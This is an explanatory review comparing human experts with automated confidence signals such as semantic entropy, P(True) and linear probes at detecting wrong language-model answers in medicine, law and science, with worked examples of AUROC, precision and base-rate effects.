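# Experts and automated confidence signals at finding wrong AI answers in medicine, law, programming and science

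## What is compared and how success is measured

A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists use these models at work, but some of the answers are wrong and read as smoothly as the right ones. There are two main ways to catch the wrong answers. An expert, a person trained in the relevant field, can read the answer, or software can compute a confidence signal, which is a score of how likely the answer is to be right. The software computes this score from the probabilities the model gave to its words, its repeated answers to the same question, the confidence it states, or its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

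A case from hospital pharmacology shows how differently experts and automated confidence signals work. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put three dosing questions to six AI systems, mostly in their free versions, between July and September 2025. One question asked about the antibiotic meropenem for a two-year-old girl who weighed 10 kg and had injured kidneys and a machine filtering her blood around the clock. In one run Claude, Anthropic's model, recommended 320 to 400 mg a day as a continuous infusion. The literature supports 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, which for this child is 800 to 1,200 mg, so Claude's daily dose was at most half the right amount. Claude also gave the dose as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, which is ten times the hourly equivalent of 320 to 400 mg a day.

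An expert can catch this by noticing that the arithmetic is wrong, or by knowing or looking up the usual range and seeing that the daily total is too low. Nephrologists, clinical pharmacologists, an intensivist and pharmacists set the study's reference doses. They each reviewed the literature, discussed every case together and consulted LexiComp, a drug reference that hospitals use. Hambrick and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician at the bedside could not normally do as much in the time available. "Expert" can therefore mean a panel with reference material or one person with little time, and the two will not catch the same errors.

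A confidence signal can register only how the model behaves, such as whether the dose changes when someone asks again. It doesn't draw on the literature or the child's condition. Here the dose did change. When an investigator put each question to Claude three times in fresh sessions, on average only 0.25 of the three possible pairs of answers matched. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a signal on this kind of variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of such repeated answers varies. Computing it takes no medical knowledge, but it stays low when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

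Variation between repeated answers is also an imperfect clue. In the dosing study, Claude's doses matched each other less often than any other system's, and Microsoft Copilot's matched six times as often as Claude's. Yet both systems scored 69% for agreement with the literature. The study had only three questions, too few to show how general this is, and it did not include a computed confidence signal.

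### Four kinds of checker

Research on "hallucination detection" often covers two other kinds of checker, whose results are easily mistaken for evidence about experts or confidence signals. A model judge is a language model prompted to label a given answer right or wrong. It relies on its own stored knowledge, which may be better or worse than that of the model that wrote the answer. A source checker is software that looks up documents and compares the answer with them. For the meropenem dose, it might retrieve a published dosing study.

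If software asks the answering model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true" as a score, that score counts as a confidence signal because it comes from the answering model. A separate model that can search databases before giving its verdict is both a model judge and a source checker.

Results for one kind of checker do not carry over to another because each works from different information. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ran several checkers on the same answers. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which had to pick which of two similar scientists fitted a description containing one fact that ruled out the other. The researchers scored each checker by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Signals of the model's uncertainty scored 0.53 to 0.58. Probes, which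 are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct, scored 0.57 to 0.66. A source checker named MiniCheck scored 0.99, but only MiniCheck was given the scientists' full profiles, and the researchers warn that the comparison is not like for like.

The ranking changed with the subject. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, ran the test on other question sets with the same small model. The table gives AUROC for four of their checkers. MiniCheck had full reference profiles only for the scientists.

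| Checker | Similar scientists | Trivia | Arithmetic word problems | Questions on a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (confidence signal) | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| SelfCheckGPT (confidence signal) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| MiniCheck (source checker) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, the source checker and semantic entropy both did about as well as chance, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers as semantic entropy does, scored 0.79. Even two signals of the same type can therefore perform differently on the same questions. No expert took part in either test.

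A detector that works on one set of questions can fail on another set from the same profession. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), one detector built on the internals of PMC-LLaMA-7B, a small medical model, scored 0.78 on the set of research questions that supplied its training examples and 0.51 on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Model judges can also differ in which items they get wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with those of a judge of another design. Both were wrong on 13% to 50% of the items that at least one of them got wrong, depending on the type of error.

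### Sensitivity, false-alarm rate, precision and AUROC

A checker either passes each answer or flags it with a visible warning that it may be wrong. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Sensitivity depends only on the wrong answers and the false-alarm rate only on the correct ones, so neither changes merely because a model makes fewer mistakes. Precision does change, because it depends on both groups. Precision is also what a person notices when working through a list of flags.

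Sensitivity means little without the false-alarm rate. In the dosing study, Claude admitted uncertainty in all 18 of its answers. If each admission counts as a flag, Claude flagged every wrong dose (a sensitivity of 1) and every right dose (a false-alarm rate of 1). ChatGPT admitted no uncertainty in any of its 18 answers, so both of its figures are 0. In either case, a pharmacist could not use the admissions, or their absence, to tell wrong doses from right ones.

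A confidence signal produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the score becomes a flag. A lower threshold catches more wrong answers but raises more false alarms. AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the signal rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one. For example, if two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An expert who says only "right" or "wrong" gives one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate rather than a curve, so to compute an AUROC for experts, researchers have to ask them how confident they are.

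Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) found that most of the published values they reviewed for factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, whose operator wants to reduce that to 5% by withholding the most doubtful answers. With an AUROC of 0.71, the operator has to withhold 52% of the correct answers as well. At 0.85 the share is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

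The simulated signal was well calibrated, meaning answers scored at 80% were right about 80% of the time. Vendors and researchers often report calibration, but it doesn't measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and its signal scores every answer at 60%, the signal is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors.

### How the share of wrong answers changes the value of a flag

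Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

A hypothetical checker with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 reviews 1,000 answers from a model that gets 100 of them wrong, then 1,000 answers from a better model that gets 20 wrong.

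| | 100 answers wrong | 20 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Correct answers flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flags | 170 | 114 |
| Precision | 47% | 14% |
| Wrong answers without a flag | 20 | 4 |

Both columns use the same checker. With the weaker model, almost half of the flags lead to a real error. With the better one, a person follows up seven flags for each error found. Flags become less trustworthy as models improve, unless the false-alarm rate also falls. To keep precision at 47% with only 20 wrong answers, the checker could raise at most 18 false alarms among the 980 correct answers, a rate of 1.8% instead of 10%. Medicine has long faced the same problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes, in a discussion of predicting violence, that even a good test gives many false alarms when the disease is rare.

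Tests of real checkers support this. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured how well software spots false references in scientific papers, using mostly errors that researchers had planted. They then calculated the precision to expect if 2% of references were false, a rate they consider realistic for a conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging references without looking anything up, caught 48% of the false ones with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At the 2% base rate, its precision would be about 16%, the best of the independent checkers. GPT-5.1 caught 84%, but its false-alarm rate was 41%, so its precision would be about 4%. With access to bibliographic databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97%, but its false-alarm rate was 48% because it tended to treat a paper missing from one database as invented. The base rate hardly affected how the checkers ranked by precision. A buyer can therefore use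 a test set full of errors to rank products, but not to estimate how many flags will be right in daily use.

Precision can be high even when errors are rare. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested model judges on 1,161 real peer reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations that expert annotators had identified. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B, trained further for the task, caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only about 7% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 (85%) and raised three or four false alarms, a rate of 0.3%. With so few hallucinated reviews, that result is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from roughly 64% to 95%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain because it rests on more than 1,100 reviews.

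Anyone setting up a checker has to estimate the base rate for their own work, since published figures vary enormously. *HalluScan* (2026) found that the same small models got 2.5% of one set of common-sense questions wrong and 93% of another set, written to provoke false beliefs. The false-alarm rate can also vary. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on newer papers, most of which postdated the model's training data. Changing only the prompt's wording moved the rates of the models they tested by 10 to 37 percentage points.

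The worked example may overstate how well confidence signals work, because it assumes that sensitivity stays at 0.8 as the model improves. Some wrong answers are confident errors, which the model gives with high probability and repeats when asked again. If improving the model mainly removes its less confident errors, confident errors will make up a larger share of those that remain, and the signal's sensitivity will fall.

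### Three questions about experts and signals

Few studies have tested people and a confidence signal on the same answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did so with 122 people from an online panel. Each person read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their AUROC was 0.59 to 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A signal computed from the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers.

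The result is weak evidence about experts. Most participants had no training in the subjects, unlike a nephrologist reading a meropenem dose, and those who judged the trivia answers were told not to look anything up. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

For people with training, there are three things to find out: in which fields and on which kinds of error experts do better than confidence signals, where the signals do better, and whether experts who can see the signal catch more errors than experts who cannot. Better information about the model's confidence does not guarantee better decisions. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanations sounded, then analysed the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong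 ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

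## How automated confidence signals are computed and which errors they miss

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software either takes the most probable one or draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the most probable token almost always comes up, and at higher values less probable tokens come up more often. Confidence signals can be based on these probabilities, on a comparison of several randomly drawn answers, on a confidence figure that the model writes out, or on the activations from which the probabilities are computed.

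### Token probabilities

The simplest signal takes the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ* that the model gave to the *n* tokens of its answer and averages their logarithms:

average log-probability = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean lower confidence. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average log-probability is −0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. Without dividing by the number of tokens, every added token would lower the total log-probability, and any long answer would look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues note that this averaging has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

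Token entropy is a related signal that uses the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next, not only the chosen one. At each step it is −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The software averages these values over the answer.

Perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens in an answer, so it can miss an error in a single token. For example, if a model gives a wrong digit in a dose a probability of 0.2 and the other 99 tokens in the answer 0.99 each, the answer's perplexity is 1.03. A harmless answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.05, so it looks more doubtful than the answer with the wrong dose.

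Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that names Paris as the French capital every time may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, entropy computed over exact wordings had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy.

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

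Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how many replies match. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, drew three answers at a temperature of 0.7 and used the share that matched the temperature-zero answer as the confidence signal. Matching answers is easy when they are numbers or multiple-choice letters. With free text, the software needs a way to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, which semantic entropy provides.

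The software first draws a set of answers. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1, plus one at 0.1 whose correctness they assessed. It then sorts the ten into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to make these comparisons. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups. If *q* is the share of answers in a group, then

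semantic entropy = −Σ *q* ln *q*,

with the sum running over all groups. Suppose that, of ten answers about the target of sotorasib, seven name KRAS G12C, two name KRAS G12D and one names KRAS G12V. The three terms are 0.7 × 0.357, 0.2 × 1.609 and 0.1 × 2.303, which add up to about 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is the natural one).

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) | Share giving the commonest answer |
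|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 100% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 70% |
| All different | 2.30 | 10% |

Semantic entropy and simple agreement can rank the same questions differently. An even split between two meanings has lower entropy than a 7/2/1 split among three, even though the most common answer in the 7/2/1 split has more support.

This version only counts answers. The full version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total for all groups to get *q*. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well, so an operator who cannot get the probabilities can count answers instead.

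The grouping step also causes errors. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The software put these in separate groups and so marked a correct answer as doubtful. The exact day does matter for some questions, such as one about a filing deadline.

Semantic entropy also gives every answer to a question the same score. In the sotorasib example, the seven right answers and the three wrong ones all score 0.80. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke each text into separate claims. They took 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, drew three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but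 it takes many model calls to check one page of text.

### Stated confidence and P(True)

Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model is prompted to add to its answer, which the software then divides by 100. The model generates this number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the token probabilities. If a model writes "90" after nearly every answer, the number is as useless for finding errors as Claude's constant admissions of uncertainty were in the dosing study.

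P(True) looks similar but works differently. The software shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the P(True) score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The score is graded even when the written reply would be a plain "Yes". On medical exam answers, Mishra and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.77 for P(True) in four small models, better than for agreement or token entropy.

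### Linear probes

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. To build a probe, researchers collect answers that they know to be right or wrong, run each one through the model and record the activations **h** at one layer, usually for the last token. They then fit a logistic classifier:

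P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))).

The product **w** · **h** is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers fit the probe by choosing the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that the formula gives high values to correct answers and low values to wrong ones, with a penalty on large weights. They then test the probe on questions they didn't use to fit it.

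Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used an even simpler classifier. They averaged the activations of correct and wrong answers separately, then scored each new answer by which average its activations were closer to. This did about as well as a fitted probe. On GPT-2, a small, old model, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the AUROC from the full data.

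Mishra and colleagues trained probes on 400 US medical licensing questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong one. On another 100 questions, the probes' AUROC was 0.73 to 0.80, depending on the model. Averaged over four writing styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand, the probes beat agreement by 0.06 to 0.11 and token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31. Their advantage over P(True) disappeared in the two larger models (7 and 8 billion parameters).

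It is risky to treat a probe's output as a probability. The scores in this study differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.34 on average, and by 0.14 after they were rescaled on separate data. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style, so a threshold set on textbook questions could give a very different false-alarm rate on clinical notes.

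### Confident errors

If all ten answers to a question are the same and wrong, they form a single group with *q* = 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0, as it is for ten identical right answers. In both cases agreement is perfect and perplexity can be close to 1, so no threshold on these signals separates this confident error from a correct answer.

Drawing more answers hardly helps when a model keeps giving the same wrong one. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, ten draws will all be identical about 90% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random draw.

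*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) shows how this limits a system that withholds doubtful answers. When the small model Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions, many of the questions had a semantic entropy of zero. The model got some of these right and others wrong, so the operator can only withhold all of these answers or none. With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based signals could not bring the error rate among released answers down to 15% or less without withholding nearly everything.

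Some confident errors are misconceptions that a model picked up from its training text, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite such misconceptions. Cho and colleagues compared several signals on it, with these AUROCs:

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
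| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probes seem to have a large lead only on misconceptions. On science exams, common-sense questions and fact checks, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, and a detector built on activations scored 0.91 to 0.97.

The test may also overstate how well the probes work. The researchers supplied a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, instead of having the models write them, and recorded the activations. A probe can score these two answers differently, but semantic entropy gives both the same score if the software computes it from new answers to the question, so it cannot do much better than 0.5. Part of the gap may therefore come from the design of the test. Cho and colleagues leave open how well their probes would work on text that a model writes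 freely.

Probes did much worse on the questions about similar scientists, where the model did write its own answers. None of the probes Hu and colleagues tested scored above 0.66. These errors have a different cause. In one of their examples, a prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as choices. A model may still pick Einstein because its training text links him so strongly with relativity that the word "not" has too little effect.

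Models make such errors even when they can answer questions about the relevant facts. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 24% of the scientist questions wrong, but in 61% of those cases it had correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, its error rate fell to 0.2%. Hu and colleagues inferred the cause from this behaviour, since they could not inspect the training text. They tested the detectors only on Llama-3.1-8B, so the low AUROCs do not show how well probes would work on the larger models that made these errors.

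A probe can also detect the model's own verdict on an answer instead of whether the answer is correct. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests don't separate them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) isolated answers on which they conflict, such as a wrong answer that the model judges to be right. The researchers derived correctness directions, which work like a probe's weights, from mathematics and film questions and applied them to general exam questions and TruthfulQA. The AUROC ranged from 0.21 to 0.49 in the 16 tests, always below the 0.5 expected by chance. The scores tended to follow the model's mistaken verdict, so a probe can miss the same confident errors as a self-check.

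### Combining entropy with a probe

Entropy signals and probes still make partly different mistakes. Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on the activations that a question produces, before the model answers, to predict the probability *p* that the answer will be right. They then combined it with an entropy score in a second logistic formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*α* × entropy + *β* × (1 − *p*) + *γ*))).

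They fitted *α*, *β* and *γ* to labelled examples. Entropy alone cannot separate two questions that both have an entropy of 0, but the combined score can if the probe gives *p* = 0.9 for one and *p* = 0.4 for the other.

On trivia questions, semantic entropy was better than the probe for Llama-3.2-3B (AUROC 0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral-8B (0.82 against 0.75). The probe was better for Qwen3-4B (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied at 0.75 for Gemma-3-4B. Their scores correlated only moderately (0.34 to 0.54). Combining the two methods improved AUROC, averaged over the four models, on all three question sets, two of which were biomedical.

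The combined scores also made the error rate more predictable. An operator might choose a target of 10% errors, set the threshold on one batch of questions and apply it to new ones. At strict targets, the entropy signals let through far more errors than the operator had allowed, for example in Ministral-8B's results on biomedical questions. The combined scores came closer to the target.

The exception was the harder of the two medical sets, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target. Phillips and colleagues attribute this to the models' low accuracy on that set, which makes the probe harder to calibrate. Their tests covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also fitted the combination on the same examples as the probe, which makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

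### Invented names and citations in long answers

A clinical summary or a legal memo mixes many correct statements with a few wrong ones, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes it, to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations.

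Claude Sonnet 4 produced the training labels by searching the web for each entity in the models' answers and marking whether it found support. The probe learned to predict these labels from the activations, and each entity's score was the highest score of any of its tokens. A second version also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes.

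The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell has the AUROC, followed by the sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 / 30% | 0.64 / 24% | 0.81 / 50% | 0.78 / 43% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 39% | 0.60 / 26% | 0.81 / 55% | 0.79 / 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 / 65% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.86 / 69% |
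| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 / 72% | 0.91 / 71% | 0.98 / 95% | 0.88 / 65% |

Semantic entropy was much less useful for detecting errors in long medical answers than in trivia answers, while the linear probe's performance fell less. The better medical probe detects 71% of invented entities. If one entity in ten is invented, Bayes' rule implies that only about 44% of the entities it flags would be inventions. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance too unreliable for high-stakes use.

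The labels contain mistakes too. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In passages with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. The method also looks only for details that do not exist, so it misses many professional errors. For example, if a memo cites a real case for a rule the case does not contain, no single entity is false.

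### Whether a probe works in another field

A hospital or law firm would like to train one probe and use it on every subject. Mishra and colleagues separately measured how three kinds of change within medicine affect such a probe. When they trained it on seven specialties and tested it on eight others, AUROC fell by only 0.03. A change in writing style lowered AUROC by about 0.10. Moving from the US licensing questions to another collection of medical questions lowered it by 0.12 for one collection and by 0.21 for MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams. On MedMCQA the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, little better than chance.

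Question format did not explain the failure, since rewriting the Indian questions in the style of the US ones left the score at 0.56. The researchers suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong options were written, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not test it directly. Knowing that a detector was tested on medical questions therefore gives a buyer little assurance.

Tests that cross subjects gave mixed results:

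- In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), probes moved between finance and medicine with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but only 0.52 to 0.74 when transport was one of the two fields. The researchers suggest that the finance and medical items were alike in turning on regulations and numbers.
- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the commoner label when it moved to other question sets. Probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs.
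- In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), researchers took a probe trained on medical questions and used it on law questions to decide when the model should look up documents. Accuracy was 42%, against 40% for a method that looked things up almost twice as often. This shows that the probe's output was useful in law, but not how many wrong legal answers it would catch.

A probe that transfers poorly to new questions can be worse than no signal. Cho and colleagues tested probes trained only on TruthfulQA on three other question sets, where the average AUROC for each model was between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fourth set it fell to between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes often rated wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on that fourth set reached 0.99, which shows that the activations contained a usable pattern that the old weights did not match. *Testing the Limits of Truth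 Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case in which probes on early layers scored near 0 on statements containing "not", because they labelled true statements false and false ones true. Probes on middle layers handled the same statements well.

Training on varied material is the best remedy so far. When Cho and colleagues trained on several question sets and tested on one they had left out, AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests). *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of true and false statement missed sycophantic falsehoods, in which a model goes along with the user's mistaken view, but a probe trained on all the kinds together detected them too. Obeso and colleagues' good results in medicine and mathematics fit this explanation,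 since their training prompts covered science, biographies, citations and court cases. They also found that probes trained only on short answers did about 0.10 worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

### What each signal requires

| Signal | Access to the model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, perplexity | Probability of each token written | Almost none |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the alternative tokens as well | Almost none |
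| Agreement, count-only semantic entropy | Text only | Several more answers per question, plus a comparison of meanings for free text |
| Full semantic entropy | Text and token probabilities | The same |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A longer prompt |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | One short extra call |
| Linear probe | Internal activations, in practice the model's weights | Labelled answers for training, then almost none |

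Models with published weights, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, supply everything in the table, so nearly all the probe results come from them. With a commercial model that runs only on its provider's computers, the customer can always compare repeated answers or ask for a stated confidence, but access to token probabilities depends on the provider and can change. GPT-4 did not return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests, so they used the count-only version. It did return them by the time they published. Before planning a system around perplexity or P(True), an operator needs to confirm that the exact model version returns token probabilities.

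Methods that use only a model's output text can also score individual answers. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) converts each of several answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then rates how unusual each answer is within the batch. This can identify one odd answer among ten, but it misses the error when all ten are wrong in the same way, because none of them is unusual.

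A customer of a closed model could also pass its answers through an open model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues found that probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when they scored text from another model. The resulting score is not strictly a confidence signal, because it does not come from the model that answered. All the probes did worse on text from larger models. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the results give little idea of how well a small open model could check the answers of a leading commercial one.

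## How to test an expert and a signal on equal terms

In a fair test, an expert and a confidence signal check the same answers, and the model wrote those answers while trying to be right. The work has six steps:

1. Choose the answers.
2. Establish which of them are wrong.
3. Fix what each checker may consult, and for how long.
4. Choose the threshold at which the signal raises a flag.
5. Compare the two checkers.
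6. Report how far the result could change with other answers and other experts.

### Choosing the answers

The best sample is a random set of answers from the same model and to the same kind of question that the checker will meet in use. Because errors can be rare, this sample may need to be large. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a language model answered 1,664 questions about patient records. An automatic grader marked 78 answers wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and agreed that 63 were wrong, including 48 with clinically significant errors. At a rate of 63 wrong answers in 1,664, researchers need about 2,600 answers to obtain 100 wrong ones.

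Many researchers plant errors instead. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons: natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, they differ between models, and finding them takes costly human work. For *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to write false answers to health questions. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) had annotators and medical students insert errors into clinical notes. About 74% of the answers in *MEDHALU* and 51% of the test notes in *MEDEC* contain an error, compared with the 4% in the Finnish records.

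### Why planted errors cannot test a confidence signal

Suppose a model recommends 100 mg of a drug and a researcher changes the dose to 10 mg. A pharmacist can compare the new dose with the usual range, whoever made the error. A confidence signal cannot assess the new dose in the same way, because the software recorded the model's confidence in "100". The model did not produce the error, so there is no record of its uncertainty when the error was made.

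Researchers can still compute a confidence signal after changing a model's answer from "100 mg" to "10 mg", but the result doesn't measure how well the signal catches the model's own errors. If they run the altered text through the model, the probability of "10" will usually be low because the model gave "100" a higher probability. The signal then catches the planted error, but for the same reason that the model didn't make it. Semantic entropy misses the planted error if the model correctly answers "100 mg" every time, because the entropy is then 0 and the altered answer passes. If researchers instead tell the model to write something false, its token probabilities partly reflect how it carries out that instruction.

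Planted errors can also be easier to recognise. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a small model to judge whether answers agreed with a reference passage. They trained a separate version for each of three question sets, and the table gives the results. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, sensitivity and accuracy.

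| Errors in the test | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written on request by GPT-3.5 (HaluEval) | 99% | about 0.1% |
| Natural (RAGTruth) | 70% | about 9% |
| Natural (TRIVIA+) | 77% | about 30% |

This checker is a model judge, and the three sets differ in more than where their errors came from. Even so, a buyer who saw only the first row would expect an almost perfect product.

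Planted errors are still useful for training and for testing what an expert notices. The model judge in *HalluPeer* that caught all 20 natural errors, though it also raised many false alarms, had trained only on planted ones. But an expert's score on planted errors may not match their score on natural ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that the bugs their contractors inserted into code were harder for people to spot than the model's own bugs in their second test set. That second set included only bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out the natural bugs that people miss.

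### Collecting enough natural errors

Researchers can raise the share of wrong answers without altering any text. Chen and colleagues kept questions where a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, then collected answers from two more models. In the resulting set, TRIVIA+, 35% of answers were unfaithful to the source passage. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) use "semi-natural" for errors that researchers provoke, for example by withholding a document the model needs. The model still tries to answer, so its uncertainty is real, but the set contains too many provoked errors.

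The answers chosen for the test must not favour either the expert or the signal. If researchers pick the answers with the highest semantic entropy, they leave out confident errors and the signal looks better than it is. Picking questions that invite misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA, includes too many confident errors and makes the signal look worse than it is.

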